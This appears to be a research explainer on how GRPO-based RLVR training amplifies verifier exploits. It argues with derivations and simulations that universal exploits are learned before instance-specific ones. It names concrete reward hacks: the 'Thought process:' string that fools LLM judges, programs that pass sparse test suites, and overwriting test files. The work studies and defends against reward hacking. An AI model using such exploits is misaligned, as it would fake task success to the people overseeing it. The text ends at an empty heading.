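# Why reinforcement learning picks up an exploit that is rewarded on every prompt before one that works on a single prompt

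## What is claimed, and how the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The model writes a solution to a maths problem or a program for a coding task, a checker passes or fails it, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for training language models, named the method. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

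During reinforcement learning, the checker that grades a model's outputs can reward wrong ones by mistake. Such an error may reward the same wrong output on every problem, or a wrong output on only one problem. The claim is that the model learns the output rewarded on every problem sooner, because of how a training step works.

### One training step

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, which is the text of one problem, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The verifier decides whether an output earns reward. It can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a test suite that runs the submitted code, or a second language model (an "LLM judge") that checks the output against a reference answer.

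Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model with it, and their settings give a sense of scale. At each step the trainer draws 32 prompts. The policy writes eight outputs to each prompt, and since it samples at random the eight differ. The verifier then marks all 256 outputs with a 1 or a 0. Next comes the part that gives the algorithm its name: it compares each output with the other outputs to the same prompt. The result is the output's advantage, its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

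Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

Suppose the verifier rewards one of the eight outputs. The mean reward is 0.125, so the rewarded output is 0.875 above the mean and the other seven are each 0.125 below it. The squared deviations add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven, one less than the group size, gives a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the rewarded output an advantage of about 2.47 and each rejected output an advantage of about −0.35.

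Division by seven is the convention of the sample standard deviation, and Lyu and colleagues follow it in their general formula for a group of eight, √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that earns reward. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes GRPO with division by the full group size, which would turn 2.47 into 2.65. The two conventions differ by the same 7 per cent in every mixed group of eight, so the choice does not favour one exploit over another. The number of rewarded outputs in the group matters far more:

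| Outputs rewarded, of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded output | Advantage of each rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In a group of eight outputs, a reward that only one output earns weighs seven times as much as a reward that seven outputs earn. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this to the standard deviation, which shrinks when nearly all outputs in a group fail or nearly all succeed. If the policy cannot solve a problem but one of its wrong outputs gets past the verifier, that output receives the largest positive advantage the formula can produce. When all eight outputs fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

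In the last stage, the update, GRPO gives the output's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The optimiser then changes the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, averaging over the length of each output. The algorithm limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* also added a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself, but Lyu and colleagues trained without it. The trainer then draws new prompts and repeats the process, 300 times in their runs.

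In this procedure, only the verifier checks whether an output is correct. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that GRPO amplifies any output the verifier accepts, even a wrong one.

### How verifiers err

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

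These rates do not show whether the errors are random, which is the property that matters most for exploits. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. If a verifier flips one verdict in five by chance, correct outputs earn reward 80 per cent of the time and wrong outputs 20 per cent of the time. No wrong output has better odds than any other, so the policy has no exploit to learn. The gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs narrows from 1 to 0.6 (in general, one minus the sum of the two error rates), which usually slows training.

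A systematic error depends on what the prompt and the output contain. For example, the verifier might accept any output with a certain keyword in it, or any number close enough to the right one. Some wrong outputs are then much more likely to be accepted than others, and the policy can shift towards them. As it does, the false-positive rate rises, so a rate measured before training can be misleading.

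### Two lasting mistakes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave LLM judges only the words "Thought process:" as an answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, accepted them on 90.9 per cent of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and 87.8 per cent of the harder problems in MATH. The words answer none of these problems, so every acceptance is a false positive, and when the model makes this error on one problem it usually makes it on the next.

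The other mistake comes from test suites. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version adds roughly 105 tests per task. Three tests leave gaps. For example, if a task asks for the largest number in a list, and that number comes last in all three tests, a program that returns the last item is wrong but will pass every time the policy submits it. The same program would fail on a task about counting vowels. Zhang stresses that random noise averages out over many attempts, whereas a gap in a test suite keeps rewarding the same wrong program on the same task.

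Universal and instance-specific exploits both rely on systematic verifier mistakes that last for the whole of training, but they differ in how many prompts they cover. A universal exploit is one output or action that the verifier wrongly rewards on all or nearly all prompts. An instance-specific exploit is a wrong output that the verifier rewards on only one prompt, so each prompt needs its own.

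Most real exploits are rewarded on more than one prompt but not on all of them. The natural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of prompts on which the verifier rewards the exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this share universality and separates it from the error rate using 64 prompts, each of which accepts exactly one wrong answer. If that answer is the same string on every prompt, its universality is 1, and if it is different on every prompt, each answer has a universality of 1/64. The verifier makes 64 mistakes in both cases, so an audit that only counted mistakes could not distinguish them.

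How often an exploit is accepted depends on the verifier as well as the exploit. When Lyu and colleagues tried "Thought process:" on 471 maths problems, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted it on 61 per cent of them, the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on 37 per cent, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted it on 1.5 per cent.

A universal exploit also doesn't have to be a fixed string. For example, a policy that overwrites the test file can do so on every coding task, whatever the surrounding code. A verifier that accepts any number near the right one is a less clear case, because the accepted numbers change from prompt to prompt but the habit of answering approximately is rewarded on all of them. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their set-up, in which a shared error has to be one identical string.

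### The claim

Some researchers report that RLVR amplifies reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. Others report that the trained policy only keeps wrong outputs it already produced before training. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the two groups studied exploits that differ in universality, meaning how many prompts an exploit works on, but nobody has measured universality in the earlier experiments.

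The claim here is narrower and concerns a universal exploit and a set of instance-specific exploits, one per prompt, that the policy is initially just as likely to produce. If one output in a hundred is a rewarded exploit, a step with 256 outputs yields between two and three of them on average in either case. Although both initially earn the same amount of undeserved reward, the claim is that the universal exploit becomes common first. This claim has four parts.

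Updates for a universal exploit are consistent across batches because the two or three exploits rewarded in each step are instances of the same behaviour, even though the prompts change. When exploits are instance-specific, the two or three rewarded in a step are unrelated wrong answers, and the next batch rewards different ones. Each prompt also comes up rarely. Lyu and colleagues trained on pools of 2,229 prompts, so at 32 per step each prompt returns about once every 70 steps, or about four times in a 300-step run, with updates from other prompts in between.

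That agreement matters mainly because one set of weights produces the outputs for all prompts, so an update that makes "Thought process:" more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. This effect of an update for one prompt on behaviour on another is called cross-prompt transfer. Li and colleagues test its role by giving each prompt its own copy of the network, which removes transfer and leaves everything else in place. Transfer can also work against an exploit. If the verifier rejects the exploit on a prompt but rewards another output in the group, the exploit gets a negative advantage, and the update tends to make it less likely on other prompts too. An exploit that is rewarded on half the prompts is therefore pushed in both directions, and the mathematics of policy gradients determines the net effect.

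The universal exploit also has an advantage in search, because reward can reinforce only what the policy has written. Suppose every exploit, universal or not, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing per output. The policy should find the universal one within about four steps, and that discovery can then transfer to every prompt. It should find some instance-specific exploit just as soon, but that one helps only on its own prompt. Each prompt gets about 34 outputs over the whole run, so the policy would find the matching exploit for only about 3 per cent of prompts.

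Which exploit the policy finds first also depends on each exploit's propensity, which is the probability that the starting policy produces it before any reinforcement. A judge may accept a line of gibberish on nine problems in ten, but the policy won't discover this if it never writes gibberish. Longer exploits tend to have lower propensity because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens at one in ten each give one chance in a thousand; ten such tokens give one in ten billion. Stock phrases are much less affected by length, since the rest of the phrase is nearly certain after the first word. Propensity can outweigh the other factors, so an ordinary bug that the policy writes one time in five on the one task where it works may well be rewarded long before a universal exploit that the policy almost never writes.

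Here, "faster" means that an exploit begins to rise measurably at an earlier training step, called its onset. It does not mean that the exploit takes fewer hours of computing or that it dominates at the end. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues have the policy answer 100 evaluation problems twice. They define an exploit's onset as the first of two successive checks at which its share of these 200 outputs is at least five percentage points above its starting share.

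That rule works better for universal exploits than for single-prompt ones. The evaluation problems are not among the training problems, so a wrong program that is rewarded on only one training task can never show up in the count, however well the policy has learned it. Zhang instead measures the share of rewarded outputs on the training tasks that are false positives. Comparing the two kinds of exploit fairly requires a count of that sort.

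## What policy-gradient mathematics predicts

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it changes a model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. For a policy with only a few possible outputs, the equations are simple enough to solve by hand. They predict how quickly an exploit becomes more common on one prompt and what changes when many prompts share the same weights.

### One prompt and two outputs

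A simple model has one prompt and a policy that can produce either the exploit, which always earns a reward of 1, or an alternative output, which earns a mean reward of q. The policy has a score for each, called a logit. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. If the exploit has probability p, the policy's expected reward is p + (1 − p)q.

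Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for each logit: the output's probability multiplied by the distance of its reward above the expected reward. For the exploit that distance is (1 − p)(1 − q), so its logit rises at a rate of ηp(1 − p)(1 − q), where η is the learning rate. The other logit falls at the same rate, so the gap between the two widens twice as fast. A softmax multiplies any change in the gap by p(1 − p) to give the change in probability:

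dp/dt = 2η(1 − q)p²(1 − p)²

While the exploit is rare, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dp/dt = 2η(1 − q)p². One factor of p arises because reward can reinforce the exploit only when the policy writes it, which happens with probability p. The other arises because a given rise in the logit increases p by an amount proportional to p, so a rare output gains fewer percentage points than a common one.

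In the solution, 1/p falls linearly with time. An exploit that starts at probability p₀ rises sharply after a time of about 1/(2η(1 − q)p₀), so one that starts ten times rarer takes ten times longer. The first doubling takes half of that time, and when nine tenths of it has passed, the exploit has reached only ten times its starting probability. An exploit that began at one in ten thousand would then be at one in a thousand, too rare to show up reliably in 200 evaluation outputs. A sudden onset is therefore not evidence that something changed at that step.

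Suk and Duan (2026) show in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* that the dependence on p holds without the two-output simplification. For any network, the gradient of the success rate s on a prompt equals s(1 − s) times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of rewarded outputs and that of rejected outputs. If the exploit is the only rewarded output on a prompt, then s equals p, so the factor s(1 − s) shrinks toward zero as p does.

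### What group normalization changes

Suk and Duan find that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, replaces s(1 − s) with its square root. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for a single prompt with a perfect verifier, where the exponent in the growth law falls from 2 to 3/2. If only the exploit earns reward, it takes the place of the correct answer in that equation, and its waiting time scales as 1/√p₀ instead of 1/p₀.

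That holds if the trainer knows the true standard deviation, but in practice it estimates it from a small group. If the exploit is much rarer than one in eight, a group of eight rarely contains more than one copy, and a single copy gets an advantage of 2.47 however rare the exploit is. The average push is then proportional to how often such a copy appears, and so to p. The wait therefore follows the 1/p law again, but is about 2.5 times shorter.

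The table gives the time, in units of 1/η, until the exploit makes up half of the outputs when nothing else on the prompt earns reward. The figures come from solving the three versions of the growth equation.

| Starting probability | No normalization | True standard deviation | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 9.8 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 207 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 100 | 2,027 |

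The first column also applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi note. If other outputs on the prompt also earn reward, the standard deviation does not shrink towards zero as the exploit gets rarer, and the 1/p law holds under either kind of normalization.

### Other sources of reward on the same prompt

So far q has been constant, but training raises it. Mei and colleagues show how much this matters with a policy that chooses among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 2/5. In RLVR, the three actions can be read as an exploit that always passes, an honest method that passes nine times in ten, and ordinary failures.

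Both runs start with a 94 per cent probability of failure. When the best action starts at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it needs more than 7,000. The best action is then five times rarer at the start, so the 1/p law alone would predict a wait about five times longer, but the actual wait is more than 70 times longer. Most of the difference comes from the second-best action. The policy moves towards it first, and the probability of the best action falls for a while. By the time the second-best action dominates, only a 0.1 difference in reward is left to move the policy to the best one.

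Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy almost always chooses one mediocre action. The worse actions it occasionally tries lower the expected reward, which gives the mediocre action a positive advantage. Because that action's probability is close to 1, its logit rises at a rate nearly equal to its advantage. The best action has a larger advantage, but its logit rises slowly because its probability is tiny.

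The trap can keep a policy from picking up an exploit or from dropping one. A policy that already solves a problem most of the time has little reward to gain from an exploit on it, so the exploit may stay rare for thousands of steps. A policy that has settled on an exploit returns to honest attempts just as slowly, or never, because the exploit may earn at least as much reward.

### Random errors and the average quality of a verifier

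Rad and colleagues ask a related question: when does a faulty verifier only slow learning down, and when does it reverse it? They group a policy's outputs on a prompt into recurring ways of answering and sort these into right and wrong. They assume random errors, with one false-positive rate for all wrong outputs and one false-negative rate for all right ones. The gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs, known as Youden's index, then measures the verifier's quality:

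J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0. If b is the total probability of wrong outputs and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, their growth law is:

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

When J is positive, wrong outputs die out, and noise only slows this. When J is zero, their share doesn't change on average, and when it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, because an output gains share when its advantage is above average and loses share when it is below. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts, and accuracy switched from rising to falling where J crossed zero.

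This is reassuring if a verifier's mistakes fall evenly on all wrong outputs, but a universal exploit breaks that assumption. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are wrong and one wrong output in a hundred is the exploit. The verifier accepts the exploit every time, rejects all other wrong outputs, and accepts 95 per cent of right ones. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent and J is 0.94, so the two-class law predicts that wrong outputs vanish. But the exploit receives an average reward of 1.0, while right outputs receive 0.95. Because the exploit has the highest reward, policy-gradient training on that single prompt will converge on it, given enough time. By then the false-positive rate has risen towards 100 per cent and J has turned negative. Rad and colleagues allow the rates to drift in this way.

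Rad and colleagues find that when all wrong outputs have the same error rate and J is positive, the probability remaining on them spreads out evenly. A systematic error instead concentrates that probability on the accepted ones.

If the verifier accepts every correct answer as well as the exploit, both earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues find that among equally rewarded behaviours, the one with the highest initial probability wins. On a prompt the policy often solves, an exploit it rarely writes should therefore lose to the honest solution. That result covers one prompt at a time, however, and training on other prompts also reinforces a universal exploit.

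### From one prompt to many

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, a method for training on partly labelled questions, derive the size of cross-prompt transfer to first order, which means for small updates. Leaving aside constant factors, the log-probability of an output y′ on a prompt x′ changes after an update on prompt x by:

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η Σᵢ Aᵢ ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)⟩

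The sum runs over the group of outputs yᵢ that the policy generated for x, each with its advantage Aᵢ. The symbol ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would most raise the log-probability of output y on prompt x. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two such changes point in similar directions, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they conflict. The neural tangent kernel is the function that assigns this number to any two prompt-output pairs.

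Yang and colleagues use the formula to argue that training on one question helps with similar ones. They assume that correct answers to similar questions have aligned gradients, that incorrect answers do too, and that a correct and an incorrect answer have unrelated gradients. They did not measure any of this. The formula depends on the verifier's rewards, through Aᵢ, and not on whether an answer is actually correct, so an update from a false positive spreads to other prompts in the same way as one from a correct answer.

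The formula makes it possible to put a number on the advantage of a universal exploit. What follows is an original calculation and not a published result, and it rests on simplifying assumptions:

- There are M prompts. On each one, the exploit starts at the same small probability p and the other outputs earn the same mean reward q.
- On each prompt, the gradient of the exploit's logit has length 1. For a universal exploit, the gradients on any two prompts have the same cosine similarity κ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.
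- Instance-specific exploits on different prompts have a similarity of 0.
- The trainer follows the exact expected gradient in small steps, without group normalization, and κ does not change.

On an isolated prompt, the exploit's logit receives a push of p(1 − q), up to the learning rate. An instance-specific exploit receives that and nothing more. A universal exploit receives the same push from its own prompt plus κ times as much from each of the M − 1 others. It therefore grows faster by a factor of:

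1 + (M − 1)κ

With 1,000 prompts and a similarity of 0.1, the factor is about 101. The table gives the factor for pools of 64 prompts (as in Li and colleagues' set-up), 1,000 prompts, and 2,229 prompts (the number Lyu and colleagues trained on).

| Similarity κ | 64 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 2,229 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 101 | 224 |
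| 1 | 64 | 1,000 | 2,229 |

The size of the whole pool matters, not the size of the batch. If the trainer draws only 32 prompts per step, a given prompt's own pushes and those from other prompts become rarer in the same proportion. Even a very small similarity between prompts can matter in a large pool, because its effect adds up over thousands of prompts.

Take-off time depends on the product of this factor and the starting probability. A universal exploit with a factor of 101 that starts out 101 times rarer than an instance-specific one takes off at the same time. If it starts out even rarer, the equations predict that the instance-specific exploit takes off first.

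A single batch shows where the factor comes from. Suppose each of 32 prompts yields one rewarded exploit with a gradient of length 1. If the gradients are unrelated, their sum has a length of √32, or about 5.7. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the length is 11.5, and if all 32 are identical, it is 32. The part of the sum that points along any one prompt's gradient grows faster with similarity. It is 1 when the gradients are unrelated, 4.1 at a similarity of 0.1, and 32 when they are identical.

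The weakest assumption is probably that instance-specific exploits have nothing in common. A program might return the last item of a list on one task and a constant on another. Both programs skip the computation, so an update that favours one may favour the other. If the instance-specific exploits have a similarity of 0.02 and the universal one has 0.1, the universal exploit's advantage across 1,000 prompts drops from a factor of 101 to about 5.

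### Exploits that the verifier accepts on only some prompts

Let u be the exploit's acceptance rate. On an accepting prompt the exploit still gains p(1 − q). On a rejecting prompt it earns 0 while the other outputs earn q on average, so its push there is −pq. Adding up the contributions from all M prompts gives the total push on a prompt where the exploit pays, as a multiple of p:

(1 − q)(1 − κ) + κM(u − q)

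The first term is nearly the push that the prompt would supply on its own. The second term comes from sharing, and its sign depends on whether the exploit's acceptance rate lies above or below the pass rate of everything else the policy writes. For 1,000 prompts, a similarity of 0.1 and a pass rate of 0.3, the numbers are:

| Acceptance rate u | Total push ÷ p | Compared with an isolated prompt |
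|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.6 | 101 times as strong |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 29 times as strong |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.9 times as strong |
| 0.2 | −9.4 | reversed, 13 times as strong |

Sharing helps an exploit when u exceeds q. When u is clearly lower, sharing makes the exploit less likely, even on prompts where the verifier would reward it. In this example, the push changes sign at an acceptance rate of 0.294. With a similarity of 0.01, it changes sign at 0.231, because weaker sharing lets the exploit persist on the prompts that reward it despite rejections elsewhere.

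Group normalization leaves the sharing threshold at q if every prompt has the same pass rate. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so an output that the verifier accepts exactly as often as the rest has an average advantage of zero.

For prompts where the verifier rejects the exploit, the corresponding formula is −q(1 − κ) + κM(u − q). At an acceptance rate of 0.5 in the same example, it gives 19.7, almost the same push as on the accepting prompts. The exploit would spread to prompts where it earns nothing, and it could become rarer there only later, as the policy learns to tell the two sets of prompts apart.

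Lyu and colleagues measured how often judges accept "Thought process:" as an answer. According to the threshold, training with a judge that accepts the phrase on 61 per cent of problems would reinforce it in a policy whose other outputs pass 30 per cent of the time, and suppress it in a policy whose other outputs pass 80 per cent of the time. Training with a judge that accepts it on 1.5 per cent of problems would suppress it in nearly any policy that can solve some of the problems. Hard training sets, where q is low, are therefore the most vulnerable. As the policy's honest pass rate rises, training can begin to suppress an exploit that it once reinforced, provided that the exploit has not already become common. The next section reports simulations that tested this threshold.

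This effect can also suppress an instance-specific exploit. Suppose the policy tends to write the same wrong answer, say 42, on many problems, and one problem's answer key wrongly lists it. The answer's acceptance rate is then 1/M. With M = 1,000 prompts, a similarity of 0.1 and a pass rate of 0.3, the push on the rewarded prompt is about −29, because rejections on the other 999 prompts outweigh the one reward. The answer can persist if the policy rarely writes it elsewhere, or if the pass rate q is so close to zero that rejections carry almost no penalty.

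### Finding the exploit in the first place

The growth equations use averages, so they don't show whether a particular run ever produces the exploit. A run with the settings of Lyu and colleagues samples 76,800 outputs. If the exploit's starting probability is one in 100,000, the expected number of times it appears, before any reinforcement, is 0.77, and the chance that it appears at least once is 54 per cent. At one in 10,000 it is nearly certain to appear, and at one in a million the chance is about 7 per cent. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, an output whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

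All of this applies equally to both kinds of exploit. If each of 2,229 prompts has its own exploit with a probability of one in 100,000, the policy should also find an average of 0.77 of them over the run. The two kinds differ in how soon the same exploit recurs. A universal exploit can recur on any prompt, so at that probability it should recur about once every 390 steps. An instance-specific exploit can recur only on its own prompt, so the expected wait is 2,229 times longer, or roughly 870,000 steps.

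At a modest similarity, one lucky hit is not enough to spread a universal exploit to every prompt. To cut the expected wait for the next hit from 390 steps to 100, the first update would have to multiply the exploit's probability on all prompts by about 3.9, a rise of 1.36 in log-probability. At a similarity of 0.1, its log-probability on the original prompt would have to rise by 13.6, which is impossible because a rise of 11.5 would already make the exploit certain there. A single discovery could shorten the wait this much only if the similarity were close to 1 and the step were large.

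A universal exploit therefore has to be rewarded repeatedly, but it has the advantage of building on rewards from every prompt. This makes exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, the natural quantity to compare with onset. A later section covers experiments that measured this relationship.

### How similar prompts are in real models

All of this depends on κ, which has rarely been measured directly. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K in *BPPO*, a method for making GRPO more efficient. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at three temperatures and kept between 10 and 100,000 of the largest entries of each gradient. They then divided the cosine similarity between the gradients of pairs of outputs by the average similarity for outputs to different prompts. Gradients from two correct answers to the same prompt were far more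 similar than gradients from answers to different prompts, and so were gradients from two incorrect answers. For a correct and an incorrect answer, the ratio was low and negative.

For ordinary solutions, then, cross-prompt similarity is only a fraction of the similarity within a prompt, which is evidence against a large κ. But Zhao and colleagues report only ratios, not the underlying similarities, so their results don't provide a value to use in the formula. They also compared worked solutions to different word problems, which share few words and fewer steps. They did not measure the case where the same short phrase appears on every prompt, which should produce much more similar gradients because the model has to learn to emit the same tokens each time.

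Another of their experiments shows the effect of updates that agree across prompts. Their method saves computation by updating on only one correct and one incorrect output per group, and they tried several ways of choosing the pair. Pairing the shortest correct output with the shortest incorrect one gave an accuracy of 76.6 per cent and an average answer of 159 tokens. Pairing it with the longest incorrect output instead cut accuracy to 39.8 per cent and the average answer to 117 tokens. The second rule rewarded brevity and penalized length in every group, whatever the problem. This is not strictly an exploit, because the verifier made no mistake, but a simple pattern common to all prompts overrode the content of the individual solutions.

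Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with one maths problem as the only training example. Accuracy on 500 test problems from MATH rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, matching training on about 1,200 problems. Updates on one prompt therefore changed behaviour on hundreds of others. They had selected the problem, and their result doesn't show whether what carried over was better reasoning or, for example, a more general habit of working through a problem in steps and stating the answer in the expected form.

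That experiment supports the idea of cross-prompt transfer but also makes the two kinds of exploit harder to distinguish. If training on one problem can produce a general habit of solving problems, training on one leaky test suite might produce a general habit of writing programs that do just enough to pass. That habit might be useful on the next task even though the wrong program itself would not be.

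Some pairs of prompts are also probably more similar than others. Suk and Duan trained a simple simulated policy with 100 possible actions on 100 random contexts, which stand in for prompts, and tracked its performance on 500 others. The policy improved quickly on some of these and not at all on others. It improved faster on those whose gradients fitted the updates about as well as the training contexts' gradients did. A universal exploit may therefore spread first among similar prompts and reach the rest later, or not at all.

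### What the equations leave out

The calculation assumes plain gradient steps, but language-model training usually uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Many runs also cap the total length of the update. Both make the size of the gradient matter less than its direction. If the exploit supplied the whole update and the optimiser fixed its length, the advantage of a universal exploit would shrink to its square root, from 4.1 to 2.0 in the batch of 32 and from 101 to about 10 across 1,000 prompts. At the start of training the exploit supplies only a small part of the update, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

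Rad and colleagues show that clipping, GRPO's limit on the gain from shifting a token's probability, does not change the average direction of learning when steps are small. But Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update points in the right direction and performance still falls to zero because the steps are too large. For real training, they find that GRPO's step size does not shrink fast enough as the success rate approaches 100 per cent, which they suggest may explain why training stalls below that level.

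Sampling noise matters most when the exploit is rare. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift because, with a finite group, the policy fluctuates around the predicted path, and the typical deviation shrinks only with the square root of the group size. If the expected number of samples that use the exploit is below 1, the predicted path is an average over runs that found the exploit and runs that did not, and no single run follows it. One run with each kind of exploit is therefore weak evidence about which is learned faster.

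Gupta and Joshi report that group-relative advantages are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. The exploit can raise reward most on hard prompts, so GRPO may reinforce it there less than the formula implies.

Results proved for prompts with separate parameters can fail when prompts share weights. Mei and Osband prove that a modified gradient always reaches the best policy when each prompt has its own parameters, then give an exact counterexample with shared parameters, in which updates from different prompts conflict and learning gets stuck part-way. On an image-classification task with a shared network, their method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard gradient, so the counterexample shows that learning can get stuck, not that it usually does. Treating the kernel as constant is another simplification, because it stays constant during training only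 in very wide networks. In a real model, κ may rise as the model comes to treat the exploit as one behaviour.

The largest omission may be interference between behaviours. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies reinforcement learning with shared parameters, where the policy generates its own training data. The behaviours the policy already performs well supply most of the useful data, and the resulting updates can set back behaviours it has yet to learn. The policy then learns one behaviour at a time, with plateaus in between, even where learning them in parallel would be faster.

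In RLVR, the outcome could depend on which behaviour spreads first. If a universal exploit spreads first, nearly every output earns reward, so most groups have uniform rewards and their advantages drop to zero. The policy then has little signal from which to learn either honest solving or instance-specific exploits. If honest solving improves first, q rises, and an exploit that the verifier accepts on 61 per cent of prompts may fall below the threshold before it is common enough to notice. The growth equations treat each exploit separately, so they can be used to rank two exploits by speed, but not to predict whether the policy will learn to solve the problems before either exploit spreads.

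## Simulations that vary how many prompts an exploit works on

The growth equations predict that shared weights help an exploit if the verifier accepts it on enough prompts and hinder it otherwise. Li and colleagues tested this with a model so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer to every prompt after each training step. They varied an exploit's acceptance rate while keeping the number of verifier mistakes constant.

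### A multiplication task with planted errors

The 64 prompts are the problems a × b with both factors from 2 to 9. The policy answers each one with a two-digit string from "00" to "99", so the correct answer to 2 × 3 is "06". The verifier accepts the correct answer and, in the main experiment, one wrong string per prompt. Li and colleagues drew the wrong strings from the 69 that answer none of the problems, so no string is an exploit on one prompt and a correct answer on another.

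The simulations set the acceptance rate by splitting the 64 prompts into equal blocks, and the verifier accepts the same wrong string for every prompt in a block. Blocks of one prompt give 64 instance-specific exploits, and a single block of 64 gives one universal exploit. Blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 fall in between. The verifier accepts one of the 99 wrong strings on each prompt, so its false-positive rate is 1.0 per cent at every block size.

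The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 weights. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained it to imitate a fixed mix of answers for each prompt. The prompt's accepted wrong string made up 3 per cent of the mix, the correct answer made up between 0 and 90 per cent depending on the prompt, and random strings made up the rest. This gave the exploits nearly equal propensity, from 3.3 per cent for the instance-specific ones to 3.6 per cent for the universal one.

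Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps, with all 64 prompts in every step. In the main experiment the policy followed the exact expected gradient, which removed sampling noise. Li and colleagues ran ten random seeds at each of five learning rates. Their headline figures use the smallest learning rate whose final reward came within 0.001 of the best, because a trainer who cannot see the true accuracy might choose it.

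The main measure is the hack fraction, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. It starts at 0.128, when the policy answers correctly 44.1 per cent of the time. The more usual pooled rate, which combines the outputs from all prompts, can mislead. The exploit supplies about 80 per cent of the rewarded outputs on a problem the model never learned, but only about 3 per cent on the problem it learned best. If training makes every rewarded output on a prompt more likely by the same factor, each prompt's hack fraction stays the same, but the unlearned problems supply a larger share of all rewarded outputs. In this task, that would raise the pooled rate by as much as 0.057.

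Training to the exact optimum with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has this effect, so the hack fraction would not change. Li and colleagues use this unchanged fraction as their baseline and report how far each run moves from it.

### Removing the shared weights

A universal exploit might do better for reasons unrelated to cross-prompt transfer. To check, Li and colleagues also trained a table with separate parameters for each prompt, which starts with nearly the same output probabilities as the transformer. An update to one prompt's parameters cannot affect another prompt, so the cross-prompt kernel is zero. If the table's hack fraction also rose with the acceptance rate, cross-prompt transfer could not be the explanation.

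A table also differs from a transformer in how it represents answers, so a stricter control gives each of the 64 prompts its own copy of the transformer. All copies start from the same checkpoint, and each trains only on its own prompt.

Li and colleagues had ordered the prompts by first factor, so a block of eight contained every problem that starts with, say, 7. The transformer could learn the rule "if the problem starts with 7, answer 37" from a single token, and large blocks might do well only because their rule is so simple. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with prompts assigned to blocks at random.

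### Hack rates at low and high acceptance rates

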